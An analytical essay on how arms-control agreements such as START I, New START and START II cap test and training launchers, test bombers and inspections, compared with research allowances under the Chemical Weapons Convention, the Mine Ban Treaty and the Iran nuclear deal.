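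The treaty required test ranges to be at least 100 kilometres from any base for silo or rail missiles and from any area where road-mobile missiles operated. Without this rule, a range with 35 missiles could have stood next to a base. The low limits on spare missiles at bases would then have been "severely undercut", according to the analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website.

Even a slow heavy truck can cover a hundred kilometres in an afternoon, but four hours is not much time to prepare a large missile, drive it that far and load it. Satellites could also spot a convoy on an open road. The rule did not restrain missiles fired directly from the range, which may reach the other country as easily as those fired from a base. Only the limits on missiles and launchers at the ranges did.

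Training facilities for ICBMs also had to be at least 100 kilometres from any test range. Each side could keep 40 real mobile launchers at its training facilities, and the distance rule separated them from the real missiles at the test ranges.

The Soviet training facility at Plesetsk was too close to the Plesetsk test range to meet this requirement. The sides let the facility stay but limited it to 12 mobile launchers, and if the Soviet Union eliminated it, this exception could not be used to reopen it. This seems a reasonable way to treat an existing site, since moving a large facility to satisfy one rule would have been expensive and 12 launchers were a small risk.

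START I allowed silo training launchers at training facilities and at silo missile bases, but each base could have only one for each missile type there. Test heavy bombers could be based only at flight test centres and bomber factories, although they could visit other airfields.

Missiles under development had their own restrictions. START I called a missile of a new type a *prototype* until it had been deployed or more than 20 of its type had flown, as long as it had no official warhead count. A side could keep prototypes at factories, test ranges and storage sites, but not at the maintenance facilities of ICBM bases or at submarine bases. According to the American analysis, this was to avoid any suspicion of secret deployment. The United States had a prototype at the time, the Small ICBM, which it might have put on mobile launchers. The definition in effect set a fairly generous development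 allowance, measured in flights, before the full rules applied.

### Visits by operational launchers

START I allowed a deployed mobile launcher to travel to a test range with its missile, and the country that owned the launcher chose how to count it. Testers sometimes want to fire a missile from a launcher that ordinary troops have been using, because a test with a specially prepared launcher may reveal little about the condition of the rest.

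The owner of a mobile launcher at a test range could count it as a mobile test launcher, in which case it used one of the side's 20 places for such launchers and could stay as long as the owner wished. Otherwise it still counted under the overall ceiling and could stay for no more than 45 days at a time. According to the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists website, no more than three road-mobile and three rail-mobile launchers could be at a range on this temporary basis at once. A range with all 20 of a side's mobile test launchers could therefore have had 26 mobile launchers for a few weeks without breaking any limit.

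The most likely reason the treaty limited visitors, even though they already counted under the ceiling, is that too many would have made the ranges hard to monitor. Someone who saw 40 launchers in a satellite picture of a range could not have told which were test launchers and which were visitors, and the owner could have described the excess as a visit. With at most six visitors allowed, a large excess was a violation whatever the owner called it. Article IV set no minimum gap between visits, so a launcher could presumably leave on the 45th day and come back soon afterwards. This hardly mattered, because the launcher counted under the ceiling the whole time.

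Rail launchers had more freedom to leave test ranges. A test train could be away for up to 30 days if it returned to the same range and did not visit any other facility on the way. Only one test train could be out at a time, carrying no more than three launchers. Each side had six movements per calendar year, and each launcher on the train counted as one, so two trips by a full train would use up the year's allowance. The exception makes sense because the weapon was designed to travel around a national railway network, which no test range can reproduce.

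### Which training equipment was disabled?

A training launcher could hold only a *training model of a missile*, which is a full-scale, inert copy that cannot be launched and differs from the real missile in ways an inspector can see. The treaty also prohibited launching an ICBM from any training launcher.

The rules went further for mobile training launchers, which had to be incapable of launching an ICBM and had to look different from real mobile launchers, and from other road vehicles or railcars, in ways that satellites could detect. The other side could therefore check the equipment by satellite without having to trust its owner's promise about how it would be used.

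Silo training launchers had no such requirement, and they might have been fully able to launch. According to the American analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website, the United States could not have verified whether a particular training silo worked, "even at a high level of intrusiveness", so a ban on working silos could not have been checked. The negotiators instead prohibited putting a real missile in a training silo or launching one from it, and a launch, at least, is hard to hide.

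Training silos at missile bases were a weak point because they were close to real missiles and the equipment for loading them. A base with one type of missile could have had one training silo and up to four spare missiles nearby. If the owner had decided to break the treaty, it could probably have had that silo ready fairly quickly. Disabling the silo could not prevent this, but the cap limited the gain to one launcher per missile type at each base.

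The same combination applied to the real mobile launchers at training facilities. They could hold only training models, and a launcher holding one could not leave the facility. START I did not require the owner to disable the launcher.

START I defined a training heavy bomber as one "not equipped" for nuclear weapons or for non-nuclear air-to-surface weapons. The Soviet side wanted this to mean that the aircraft *could not* be equipped for them. Under the final agreement, however, an aircraft could qualify even if engineers could later refit it to carry weapons. It still had to meet the treaty's conversion requirements and have distinguishing features, which its owner chose. In July 1991 Soviet negotiators complained that the American choices would be inadequate, and the United States replied that each side had a responsibility to choose "meaningful" ones. If either side found the other's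 features insufficient, it could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which took over the role the Standing Consultative Commission had played under SALT.

Test launchers and test heavy bombers could not be disabled in any of these ways, because a test launcher that cannot launch is useless.

### Old missiles and unused launch pads

Both countries had missiles that were out of service but could still be useful for research flights. START I defined a missile type as *retired* if a side had it in service when the treaty took effect and later got rid of all its operational launchers. A *former* type was one that had already left service by then. The treaty listed only two, the American Minuteman I and Polaris A-3.

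Missiles of retired types, other than mobile ICBMs, did not count toward the limit of 35, later 25, missiles at test ranges. A side could therefore have retired a type of silo missile and moved hundreds of them to a range. It would have gained little by doing so, because launchers for retired missiles still counted toward the limits on test launchers, so it could not have fired more missiles at once than before. Silos set aside for retired missiles also could not be used to flight-test any type still in service.

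START exempted one launcher from the count entirely, a Minuteman I test launcher at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, but only as long as the United States did not convert it to launch anything else.

Cape Canaveral also needed an exception. SALT II had named it as an American test range for ICBMs, but the United States did not declare it as one under START I. Six unused *soft-site launchers*, which are fixed land-based launchers other than silos, remained there. START I generally allowed these only at test ranges and space launch facilities, so the United States would otherwise have had to declare a facility there or destroy the launchers. The two sides agreed that the six could stay as they were, but that the United States would have to declare the site before any of them held or launched an ICBM or SLBM. Declaring the site would bring it under the relevant limits.

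### What inspectors could check

The SALT agreements depended on national technical means. START I added on-site inspections. The US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* lists test ranges among the places inspectors could visit, along with training facilities for ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers.

Each side could make 15 "data update" inspections a year to check the declared numbers, with no more than two at any one facility. The procedure gave the host little time to hide anything:

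1. The inspecting side announced an inspection at least 16 hours before its team landed, but it named only the point of entry and the timing.
2. The team named the site between 4 and 24 hours after its expected arrival.
3. Within an hour the host had to stop missiles, mobile launchers and any closed vehicle large enough to hold one from leaving the site.
4. The host had nine hours from the naming of the site to get the team there, or 24 hours for a base with road-mobile missiles.

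The host therefore knew at least 20 hours ahead that an inspection was coming, but it had only about an hour to move equipment out of a particular test range. A team of up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours at the site, and the escorts could agree to extend this by eight hours. Inspectors could not take their own photographs, but if something looked doubtful, the host took pictures at their request and each side kept a copy.

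Article IV limited each side to 50 storage and repair facilities for missiles. According to the American analysis, the reason was the inspection quota. Fifteen visits a year would have covered few of the sites if each side had spread its missiles over hundreds of them. The same reasoning applies to the rule that kept test launchers at test ranges. With fewer permitted places, each inspection covered a larger share of them, and a launcher seen anywhere else was immediately suspicious.

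The inspection rules had gaps. They mostly excluded silos, so each side had to rely on satellites and the other's declarations to check test silos. Inspectors also could not examine the engineering models at Hill. The list of places open to data update inspections omits flight test centres for heavy bombers, even though the bombers there might have been able to carry nuclear weapons. When inspectors named an ordinary bomber base, most of its bombers had to stay, but declared test heavy bombers could leave. Test heavy bombers were probably the weakest point in the scheme, and the limit of 20 was the main protection.

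Inspectors also raised questions about objects of no military importance. The US State Department's *Supplemental Documents* (2002) include a statement about an inert copy of a Poseidon SLBM that Russian inspectors had noticed at a naval museum in Washington. The copy had been there since 1980. The United States had mistakenly left it off its list of display items and promised to add it. In another statement, the United States explained that a device at its training facility in King's Bay, Georgia, had never been designed or used as an SLBM launcher.

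### Changes each side had to report

Each side had five days to report any change in its numbers of limited items, according to the notification rules on the Federation of American Scientists website. The report had to give the number and type of the items, their location and the date of the change. For changes involving a fixed test launcher, the US State Department's *Notification Protocol* also required the launcher's map coordinates. The other side could then compare the report with its own satellite pictures.

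The rules also covered losses. If an accident destroyed a limited item, the owner had to report the approximate place and date and, if known, the circumstances. If the item was damaged beyond repair, the owner had to explain how. These requirements made it harder to report a launcher as lost and secretly keep it. They appear in the American analysis, a copy of which is held by the Federation of American Scientists.

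START I also required notice of every ICBM and SLBM flight test, including the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads would come down. SALT II had exempted many single launches within a country's own territory. The START I notices let each side compare the other's test launches with the equipment it claimed to need for them. A side that kept 40 test launchers and seldom used them would have found them hard to justify, although the treaty set no minimum number of tests.

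### Declared holdings, 1990–2009

The two sides declared their test and training equipment in a memorandum attached to the treaty, with initial figures for 1 September 1990. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, the memorandum listed totals for test launchers, training launchers, missiles at test ranges and test heavy bombers in a separate section from the main figures on deployed forces.

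After the Soviet Union broke up, the parties to START I were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. They exchanged new figures every six months (Arms Control Association, *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces*), so each government could see how close the others were to their limits.

The public summaries had much less detail. An August 1991 fact sheet on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (1991) gives the 1990 figures only for weapons under the treaty's main limits. A later State Department summary, in DefenceTalk's *Updated numbers published showing strategic arms reductions*, gives only what the department called "the more significant aggregate data". These summaries don't show whether holdings of test and training equipment rose, fell or stayed close to the limits between 1990 and 2009. Without that trend, we also can't tell whether the limits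 forced either side to give anything up.

The American analysis gives two figures from the start of the period. The United States had three silo models at Hill, one fewer than the limit. Neither side had more than ten storage and repair facilities for missiles in September 1990, although each was allowed 50. Evidently some of the limits in Article IV were close to what a side already had, and others were far above it.

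The timetable for test launchers is a weaker clue. START allowed 25 fixed test launchers for the first seven years and 20 after that, which suggests that at least one side had more than 20 in 1991 or expected to need more than 20 while it was reducing its forces.

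## Why did New START put test launchers under its overall ceiling?

START I kept its allowances for test and training equipment outside its main ceiling, each with its own limit. New START dropped most of these limits. It counted test and training launchers under a ceiling of 800 that also covered operational forces, largely because it used a different rule for counting launchers.

### Three limits and a new counting rule

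Article II of New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* on strategic offensive arms, set three central limits. Each side had seven years from entry into force, until 5 February 2018, to come down to:

- 700 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, deployed and non-deployed together

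The outline that Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in July 2009 had only two limits, one on missiles and bombers and one on warheads. Negotiators added a third limit, the overall ceiling, during the talks, according to a Department of Defense summary of the treaty. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that this ceiling was meant to restrain breakout.

Such a ceiling was less necessary under START I because that treaty counted even empty silos as deployed. New START's narrower definition of "deployed" was more accurate, but without the ceiling of 800, a side could have removed the missiles from 200 silos, reported 200 fewer deployed missiles and kept the silos for later.

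Once there was a ceiling for launchers out of service, it made sense to put test launchers under it too, because a test silo is about as useful as an empty operational one to a side planning a breakout. This is probably why the negotiators did not set a separate limit on test launchers, although the American analysis does not state the reasoning.

The treaty did not treat all test and training items alike:

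| Item | Counts toward 700 | Counts toward 800 | Limit of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo or mobile test launcher | No | Yes | None |
| Silo training launcher | No | Yes | One per missile type at each silo base |
| Test heavy bomber | No | Yes | Ten |
| Soft-site launcher used for tests, training or space launches | No | No | None |

### A hundred places

A side with 700 deployed missiles and bombers had 100 places left for everything else. Suppose it had two submarines in overhaul with 20 empty launch tubes each, 20 bombers under repair and 15 empty silos. These would take 75 places and leave 25 for test launchers, training launchers and test bombers. If the side wanted 30, it would have to destroy or convert five launchers or bombers. Finishing the repairs on five bombers would not help, because they would become deployed again and raise the deployed total to 705.

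The United States was nearly in this position in 2023. According to HSToday's *U.S. Releases Nuclear Weapons Data, Urges Russia to Reciprocate*, it had 662 deployed missiles and bombers and a total of 800 under the third limit, the most allowed. It therefore had 138 non-deployed launchers and bombers, and it could not have added a test silo without removing another launcher or bomber from the count.

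Test launchers counted toward the total of 800 like any others, but the other two limits treated them differently. A loaded silo at a missile base counted toward the 700 and its warheads counted toward the 1,550, while neither the silo nor any warheads on its missile counted if it was at a test range. New START also had no equivalent of START I's limit of 25 missiles at test ranges, and its article on locations did not require any distance between a range and a base.

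In theory, then, a side could have had 700 deployed missiles and bombers and another 100 armed missiles in test launchers. If each of those 100 missiles had ten warheads, like a new Russian missile that the Congressional Research Service mentions, they would have carried 1,000 warheads outside the limit of 1,550. That is four times the 250 warheads possible at test ranges under START I.

But it was an unlikely way to cheat. The side would have had no places left for submarines in overhaul or bombers under repair, and a hundred test silos would have been conspicuous when the United States had fewer than ten. The treaty also banned concealing missiles and launchers at test ranges, although it allowed some covering at ICBM bases.

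Under New START, a new silo counted only once its door was installed and closed, whereas under START I it counted when builders finished digging and pouring concrete. A side could therefore have dug extra test silos and left off the doors without any of them counting toward its limit of 800. Satellites would probably have spotted the silos, but they would not have violated the treaty.

### Launchers outside the ceiling

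The treaty classed soft-site launchers, such as open launch pads, as neither deployed nor non-deployed when their owner used them for testing, training or space launches, so they did not count toward the ceiling of 800.

Soft-site launchers were likely exempted because a missile on an open pad is easy to see and destroy, which makes it a poor weapon to keep on standby. The exemption also suited the United States, which had only soft-site launchers at its space launch facilities, so none of them counted toward its limit of 800.

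The wording left some room for argument. The American analysis of Article II exempts soft-site launchers "when used for testing, training, or space launch". On that reading, a pad with an armed missile on standby would lose the exemption and count as deployed. The definition of soft-site launchers and the Defense Department's summary do not include this condition. A side that built dozens of pads could have relied on the looser wording, and no numerical limit would have stopped it.

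The United States also had seven full-scale silos that counted as training launchers under START I but did not count under New START. Four were training silos at its three ICBM bases, and three were the engineering models at Hill Air Force Base. New START defined an ICBM launcher by what its owner intended or used it for, and since nobody intended to launch a missile from these silos, they did not qualify as launchers.

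This seems reasonable for a model that engineers use to test equipment, but it brought back a question about intentions that START I's reliance on location was meant to avoid. It also saved the United States seven of its 800 places. There is no direct evidence that this saving was the motive, but a shared ceiling gives each side a reason to define its equipment so that it isn't counted, and a ceiling on AI chips would do the same.

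Another five silos, at Vandenberg Air Force Base, were outside the limits because the United States had converted them to hold missile-defence interceptors before signing the treaty. In return, it had to show Russia the converted silos, and later show that it had not converted them back.

New START had a separate exemption for new missiles. Prototypes, which it defined much as START I had, did not count toward the 700 or the 1,550, so that a side could change or cancel a programme before the missile counted against its limits. Prototypes still needed identification numbers, and New START retained START I's ban on keeping them at certain bases.

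### Permitted places and inspections

Article IV of New START allowed test launchers only at test ranges. Training launchers could be at ICBM bases, training facilities or test ranges. The treaty kept START I's limit of one silo training launcher per missile type at silo bases, but only the overall ceiling of 800 limited the number of training launchers at training facilities and test ranges. It had no separate rules for mobile training launchers because Russia said it had no such launchers.

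One test range under the treaty was outside Russia, at Leninsk in Kazakhstan (called Tyura-Tam in SALT II), and did not appear in the shared database of forces and sites. Russia had to notify the United States when it moved ICBMs to or from Leninsk. But American inspectors presumably could not go there, since the database also listed the places open to inspection.

Each side could make eight "Type Two" inspections a year, with no more than two at any one site. These covered non-deployed equipment at test ranges, training facilities and other places. At a test range, inspectors could look inside one test silo that the host had declared empty. This was an improvement on START I, which had mostly kept inspectors away from silos.

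Inspectors could not require the host to remove a missile from a loaded test silo. They could read the identification number of a missile on a mobile test launcher, but not of one in a silo, where the number was hard to reach. Inspectors counted warheads only during "Type One" inspections, which were for operational bases, so inspecting a test range would not have shown whether the missiles in its silos were armed.

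Silo training launchers were entirely exempt. According to the American analysis, this was because the features that distinguish a dummy missile from a real one are hard to see once the missile is inside a silo.

### Ten test bombers

Each side could have at most ten test heavy bombers and had to base them at flight test centres, which inspectors could not visit. The only reason the analysis gives for the limit is that test heavy bombers "are not subject to inspection".

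A cap can partly replace inspections, which make cheating more likely to be discovered, because it reduces what a side can gain by cheating. Ten bombers with 20 cruise missiles each could carry 200 weapons, about 13 percent of the warhead limit. That is a large number, but the other side could plan for it. Without a cap, a side could have moved any number of nuclear bombers to a flight test centre and kept them there permanently, out of the inspectors' reach.

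A cap helps only if the other side can count the items. This was fairly easy for heavy bombers, which are large and spend much of their time in the open at known airfields. Each bomber had an identification number, and when inspectors visited an air base, their hosts had to tell them how many test bombers were there. A limit of ten would have been hard to verify if the aircraft had been small enough to hide in a warehouse.

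The two sides also gave up relatively little by leaving test bombers uninspected. At air bases, inspectors could check the weapons on up to three bombers, but neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, and the treaty counted one warhead for each deployed bomber regardless of what it carried.

The explanation still does not show why the limit should be ten test bombers. START I allowed 20 test bombers alongside an overall ceiling of 1,600, and New START halved both figures, to 10 and 800. The negotiators may have scaled down the old number, although the matching proportions could be a coincidence.

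The other weakness is that inspectors could not see bombers at repair and production facilities, just as they could not see test bombers. Those facilities were not on the list of places open to inspection, and there was no special limit on the number of bombers there. In March 2013 the United States had 21 bombers at such facilities and only three test bombers.

The best defence of the rule is probably that repairs are temporary. A bomber under repair normally goes back to a base that inspectors can visit, whereas a test bomber can stay at its flight test centre for its entire service life. But Article IV set no time limit on repairs, so this difference held only if the owner finished them.

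All inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. From then on, both sides had to rely on numerical limits, satellites and declarations for their ordinary bombers too.

### Declared holdings after 2011

The two sides exchanged full data every six months, but the public saw much less of it. Each side could publish its own figures and the three totals, but needed agreement to publish anything else about the other. The United States had published Russian data under START I but agreed to stop at Russia's request during the New START negotiations, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for the federation, still noted the lack of detailed official Russian figures in *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* (2018), which describes the last American reductions.

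The State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2013) lists American test holdings as of 1 March 2013. The United States had seven test launchers, six for the Minuteman III and one for the retired Peacekeeper, and none for SLBMs. It also had three test bombers, one B-2A and two B-52Hs.

These figures are by type, not by site. The treaty prohibited publishing site coordinates unless both sides agreed. The United States test-fires its Minuteman III missiles from Vandenberg in California, so the six launchers for that missile were presumably there.

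The ten test items were part of the American total of 1,028, as one can confirm by adding up the categories. They were a very small part of the equipment out of service:

| Non-deployed American items, March 2013 | Number |
|---|---|
| Silos without missiles, other than test launchers | 101 |
| Submarine launch tubes without missiles | 104 |
| Bombers at repair or production facilities | 21 |
| Test launchers | 7 |
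| Test heavy bombers | 3 |
| Total | 236 |

The United States could therefore meet the ceiling by removing empty silos and launch tubes, without changing its test programme. Kristensen reported that it later disabled 56 submarine launch tubes. It had completed its reductions by September 2017. If it still had ten test items in 2023, they took up about 7 percent of its 138 non-deployed places.

Only totals are available for Russia. The table's figures for the first exchange come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, and those for the next two years come from official fact sheets, including *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012). The non-deployed figures come from subtraction.

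| Date of data | US deployed | US total | US non-deployed | Russian deployed | Russian total | Russian non-deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2011 | 882 | 1,124 | 242 | 521 | 865 | 344 |
| 1 March 2012 | 812 | 1,040 | 228 | 494 | 881 | 387 |
| 1 March 2013 | 792 | 1,028 | 236 | 492 | 900 | 408 |

Russia was well below 700 deployed missiles and bombers from the start, so that limit did not require it to cut anything, but the overall ceiling of 800 did. Russia's non-deployed total rose by 64, to 408, in the first two years, which was legal because the limits did not apply until 2018. Some of the 408 may have been test launchers, but the totals do not show how many, or whether the ceiling made Russia give up test equipment or only empty launchers.

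Both countries met the limits by the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service. After Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the United States voluntarily published its three totals and urged Russia to do the same.

### START II's ban

START II, which the United States and Russia signed on 3 January 1993, would have left no test allowance for land-based missiles with more than one warhead. The treaty's main aim was to eliminate these missiles. They are dangerous in a crisis because one incoming warhead can destroy several warheads on the ground, which gives each side a reason to fire first.

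Article II of START II, as reproduced in Massimo's *START II*, gave each side until 1 January 2003 to eliminate all its launchers for ICBMs with multiple warheads or convert them for missiles with one warhead. The article specifically included test and training launchers. From the same date, neither side could produce or flight-test ICBMs with multiple warheads.

This is consistent with the usual reason for a test allowance, which is that a state has to test the missiles it keeps in service. Once a missile was banned, that need was gone, and a test launcher for it would mainly have preserved the ability to bring it back.

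An exception for space launches let each side keep launchers for the smaller multiple-warhead missiles at its space launch facilities and fly the missiles from there, within START I's rules. START I had originally limited each side to 20 launchers at these facilities. A satellite launch tests many of the same parts as a missile test, so a side would have kept some of its experience with the banned missiles. Each side had to give up even its space launch facility launchers for heavy ICBMs, the largest class, but it could use up its remaining heavy missiles by launching satellites with them.

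START II never entered into force, so none of this took effect. Russia's parliament did not ratify the treaty until April 2000, by which time the two governments had agreed to move the deadline to 2007. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. New START let each side choose its own mix of weapons instead of reviving the ban, so test launchers for missiles with multiple warheads remained legal.

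### After February 2026

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, it ended the ceiling of 800, the limit of ten test bombers, the rules on where each side could keep its test and training launchers, and the ban on hiding missiles at test ranges.

No later treaty has replaced these rules. In August 2026 Kommersant reported that the two governments were not holding talks. A separate 1988 agreement requires each side to notify the other before launching an ICBM or SLBM, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to observe that agreement. The agreement does not limit the number of test launchers.

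For now, neither side has much reason to disguise operational launchers as test launchers, because there is no ceiling to evade. The problem would return with a new treaty, and negotiators would need to know how many test launchers each side had at the start. The United States last received full Russian data under New START before the suspension in 2023.

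## How do other treaties limit stocks kept for research and training?

Three agreements on weapons or weapons materials cover items small enough to keep indoors, where satellites can't count them, and all three allow some for research or training. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows research stocks for stated purposes and limits their weight. The Mine Ban Treaty also states the purposes but sets no numerical limit. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran specified which machines Iran could use for research, where, and in most cases how many.

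### One tonne of chemical agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. It sorts the chemicals it controls into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous ones, such as sarin and sulfur mustard, which have little use except as weapons. States still need small amounts to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes, and a few of the chemicals have medical uses.

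The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Regime for Schedule 1 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* allows a state to have these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The types and quantities must be "strictly limited to those which can be justified for such purposes". A state cannot hold more than one tonne in total at any time, or acquire more than one tonne in any year.

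Each weight limit prevents something the other would allow. If only holdings were limited, a state could make and use up 200 kilograms a month, or 2.4 tonnes a year, without ever holding a full tonne. An annual limit alone would let it store a tonne every year and have ten tonnes after a decade. The purpose test also applies, so a state with 600 kilograms and a research programme that needs 20 is in violation even though it is well under a tonne.

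One tonne is small by military standards. Eight states declared a total of about 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2025), the annual report of the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. If all 193 members kept a full tonne for research, their combined stock would be less than 0.3 percent of that. But much smaller amounts can kill. The cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995 used a few kilograms of impure sarin and killed more than a dozen people.

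Laboratories seem to work with far less than the limit. OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2018* (2019) recorded that six transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals between member states in 2017 totalled about 0.3 grams. Most states are therefore probably well below the limit, although the OPCW does not publish how much each one holds.

### Small vessels and small quantities

A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals has to do most of the production at a "single small-scale facility". No reaction vessel there can exceed 100 litres, and the vessels larger than 5 litres can total at most 500 litres. The production lines cannot be set up for continuous operation, so staff have to work in batches.

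The vessel limits make it slow to produce much more than a tonne, but they would not keep production under a tonne by themselves. If each batch in a full set of vessels yielded 50 kilograms (an invented figure), the facility would reach a tonne after 20 batches. The limits are also easy to check, because an inspector can measure a tank in minutes, whereas checking a year's output means going through records and stocks.

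The treaty allows smaller quantities elsewhere:

| Place | Permitted purposes | Most it can produce in a year | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | One tonne, less whatever the state acquires elsewhere | Yes |
| One further facility | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each | No |

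The treaty does not limit the number of facilities in the last two rows, but their output still counts toward the national tonne. A hundred laboratories making 99 grams each could produce almost 10 kilograms a year without declaring any of it. The negotiators presumably accepted this because inspecting every university laboratory that makes a few grams of a toxin would take inspectors' time for little benefit. Protective work does not get this exemption, probably because testing a gas mask against a nerve agent is the permitted activity closest to weapons work.

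Chemicals could also be diverted through transfers. A state can send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member, and the recipient cannot pass them on to a third state. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a transfer. The only exception is medical or diagnostic shipments of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, which need notice only by the time of transfer.

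### Who declares a facility, and who inspects it

There were 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities in 24 states at the end of 2024, barely more than the 26 in 23 states that the OPCW counted at the end of 2018. One of the additions is in India, whose national authority for the convention, NACWC, listed one facility every year from 2007 to 2020 and two from 2021.

A state has to send the OPCW a technical description of each facility. For the single small-scale facility, this must include an equipment inventory and diagrams. By the end of March each year, the state declares what the facility made, used and stored in the previous year, including the largest quantity in store at any time. At least 90 days before each year starts, it declares what the facility will make and why. Of the 24 states, 21 filed their plans for 2026 on time, according to the OPCW's *Status of Submission of Annual Declarations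 Regarding Projected Activities and Anticipated Production* (2025). Belgium, Finland and Serbia filed theirs within about a month after the deadline.

Inspectors visited 11 of the 28 facilities in 2024, or 39 percent, and spent an average of 21 inspector days on each. They made 11 visits in 2018 and 11 in 2010 (OPCW 2011). At that rate, inspectors visit each facility about once every two and a half years. By comparison, they visited 3 percent of the plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large amounts.

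The pandemic interrupted the OPCW's inspections, as it did those under New START. Inspections of industrial and research sites fell from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020 but recovered to 200 by 2024, whereas the United States and Russia never resumed theirs. An international inspectorate with its own staff and budget may be harder to stop than visits that two rivals must arrange with each other, although the war in Ukraine makes this comparison difficult.

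The purpose test differs between sites. At the smaller facilities, inspectors have to verify that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". The corresponding paragraph for the single small-scale facility requires them to verify that the state has declared its production correctly and that the total is no more than a tonne, but does not mention needs. So inspectors mainly check the amount at the site that can make the most, and they would ask few questions about whether a state making 300 kilograms a year there needed that much.

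None of this helps with facilities that a state does not declare, though the cap may have helped to keep declared research small. Russia is not among the 24 states in the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) that declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026. The British government holds Russia responsible for the nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. The OPCW has spent more than ten years trying to establish what Syria left out of its declarations. In both cases, the suspicion concerns secret work rather than an allowance that grew too large.

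### "The minimum number absolutely necessary"

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or trips a wire. Article 3 lets a state keep some to develop techniques for detecting, clearing and destroying mines, and to train people to use those techniques. The state may keep no more than "the minimum number absolutely necessary" for those purposes. The treaty does not say what that number is or who decides, so in practice each state decides for itself.

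During the negotiations and in later meetings, many governments said they understood the phrase to mean hundreds or thousands of mines, not tens of thousands. This range was never part of the treaty, but it seems to have had some effect. In the treaty's first years, Croatia cut the stock it planned to keep from 17,500 mines to 7,000, Ecuador from 16,000 to 4,000, and Spain from 10,000 to 4,000. Campaigners were pressing all three countries at the time, so the informal range doesn't fully explain the cuts.

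In the first half of the 2020s, between 60 and 70 of the Mine Ban Treaty's roughly 165 members kept mines under Article 3, and around 30 of them kept more than a thousand each. Together they held more than 100,000 mines. Finland had the largest stock, at about 16,000, and Bangladesh had about 12,000. Finland joined the treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, so it kept less than 2 percent of its arsenal. At one mine per metre, 16,000 mines would cover 16 kilometres of Finland's border with Russia, which is more than 1,300 kilometres long.

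The military risk was therefore small, and the more telling problem is that many of these mines went unused. A state that trains with live mines uses some of them up, so its stock should fall over time unless it adds mines found during clearance. Yet many states have reported the same total, or nearly the same, year after year. Any count of such states is rough, because only about half the members have filed an annual report in recent years. The report must state how many mines a member keeps and which institutions hold them, but the form for reporting how the mines were used is voluntary.

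An unchanged total does not prove bad faith. An army may train with inert copies and keep its live mines for testing a new detector, or an official may copy last year's figure into this year's form. But it is hard to see how thousands of mines that nobody has touched for ten years can be the minimum number absolutely necessary. Most members keep no mines. Some of them have no minefields to clear, which weakens the comparison, but others train people without a live stock.

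The wording made it hard for other members to challenge Finland's figure. The treaty has no inspectorate or routine inspections. A state that doubted the figure would have had to show that Finnish engineers could manage with fewer mines, using information that only Finland had. If the treaty had set a limit of 5,000, that state could have pointed to the figure in Finland's own report.

Finland has since left the treaty. It withdrew in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia, as did Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland within a few weeks of that date. Article 3 no longer applies to the mines Finland had kept for training. They would be of little use for rearming compared with new production, but a state that leaves a treaty keeps its exempted stock, whether or not the stock had a cap.

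### Iran's research centrifuges

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which Iran concluded with six other countries and the European Union in July 2015, was much more specific. It limited Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas very fast, which partly separates the heavier and lighter isotopes. Engineers connect many centrifuges in a *cascade*, in which each stage enriches the gas a little more.

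For ten years, Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges at Natanz, all of its oldest type, the IR-1. Newer types were for research only. The deal's first annex set out what Iran could test with uranium during those ten years:

| Type | First eight and a half years | Last year and a half |
|---|---|---|
| IR-4 | One machine and a cascade of up to 10 | The same |
| IR-5 | One machine | The same |
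| IR-6 | Single machines and "intermediate cascades" | Up to 30 machines |
| IR-8 | Single machines and "intermediate cascades" | Up to 30 machines |

Iran could also run mechanical tests, without uranium, on up to two single centrifuges of each of seven types. All tests with uranium had to take place at one pilot plant at Natanz, and mechanical tests only there or at a research centre in Tehran.

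Iran also could not collect enriched uranium from this research. After the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades separated the gas, Iran had to mix the enriched and depleted streams back together, which returned the uranium to its original enrichment level. The pipes were welded so that no one could draw off the enriched gas. Engineers could still learn how well the machines worked. The rule limited how Iran used the machines, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance by looking at the pipes.

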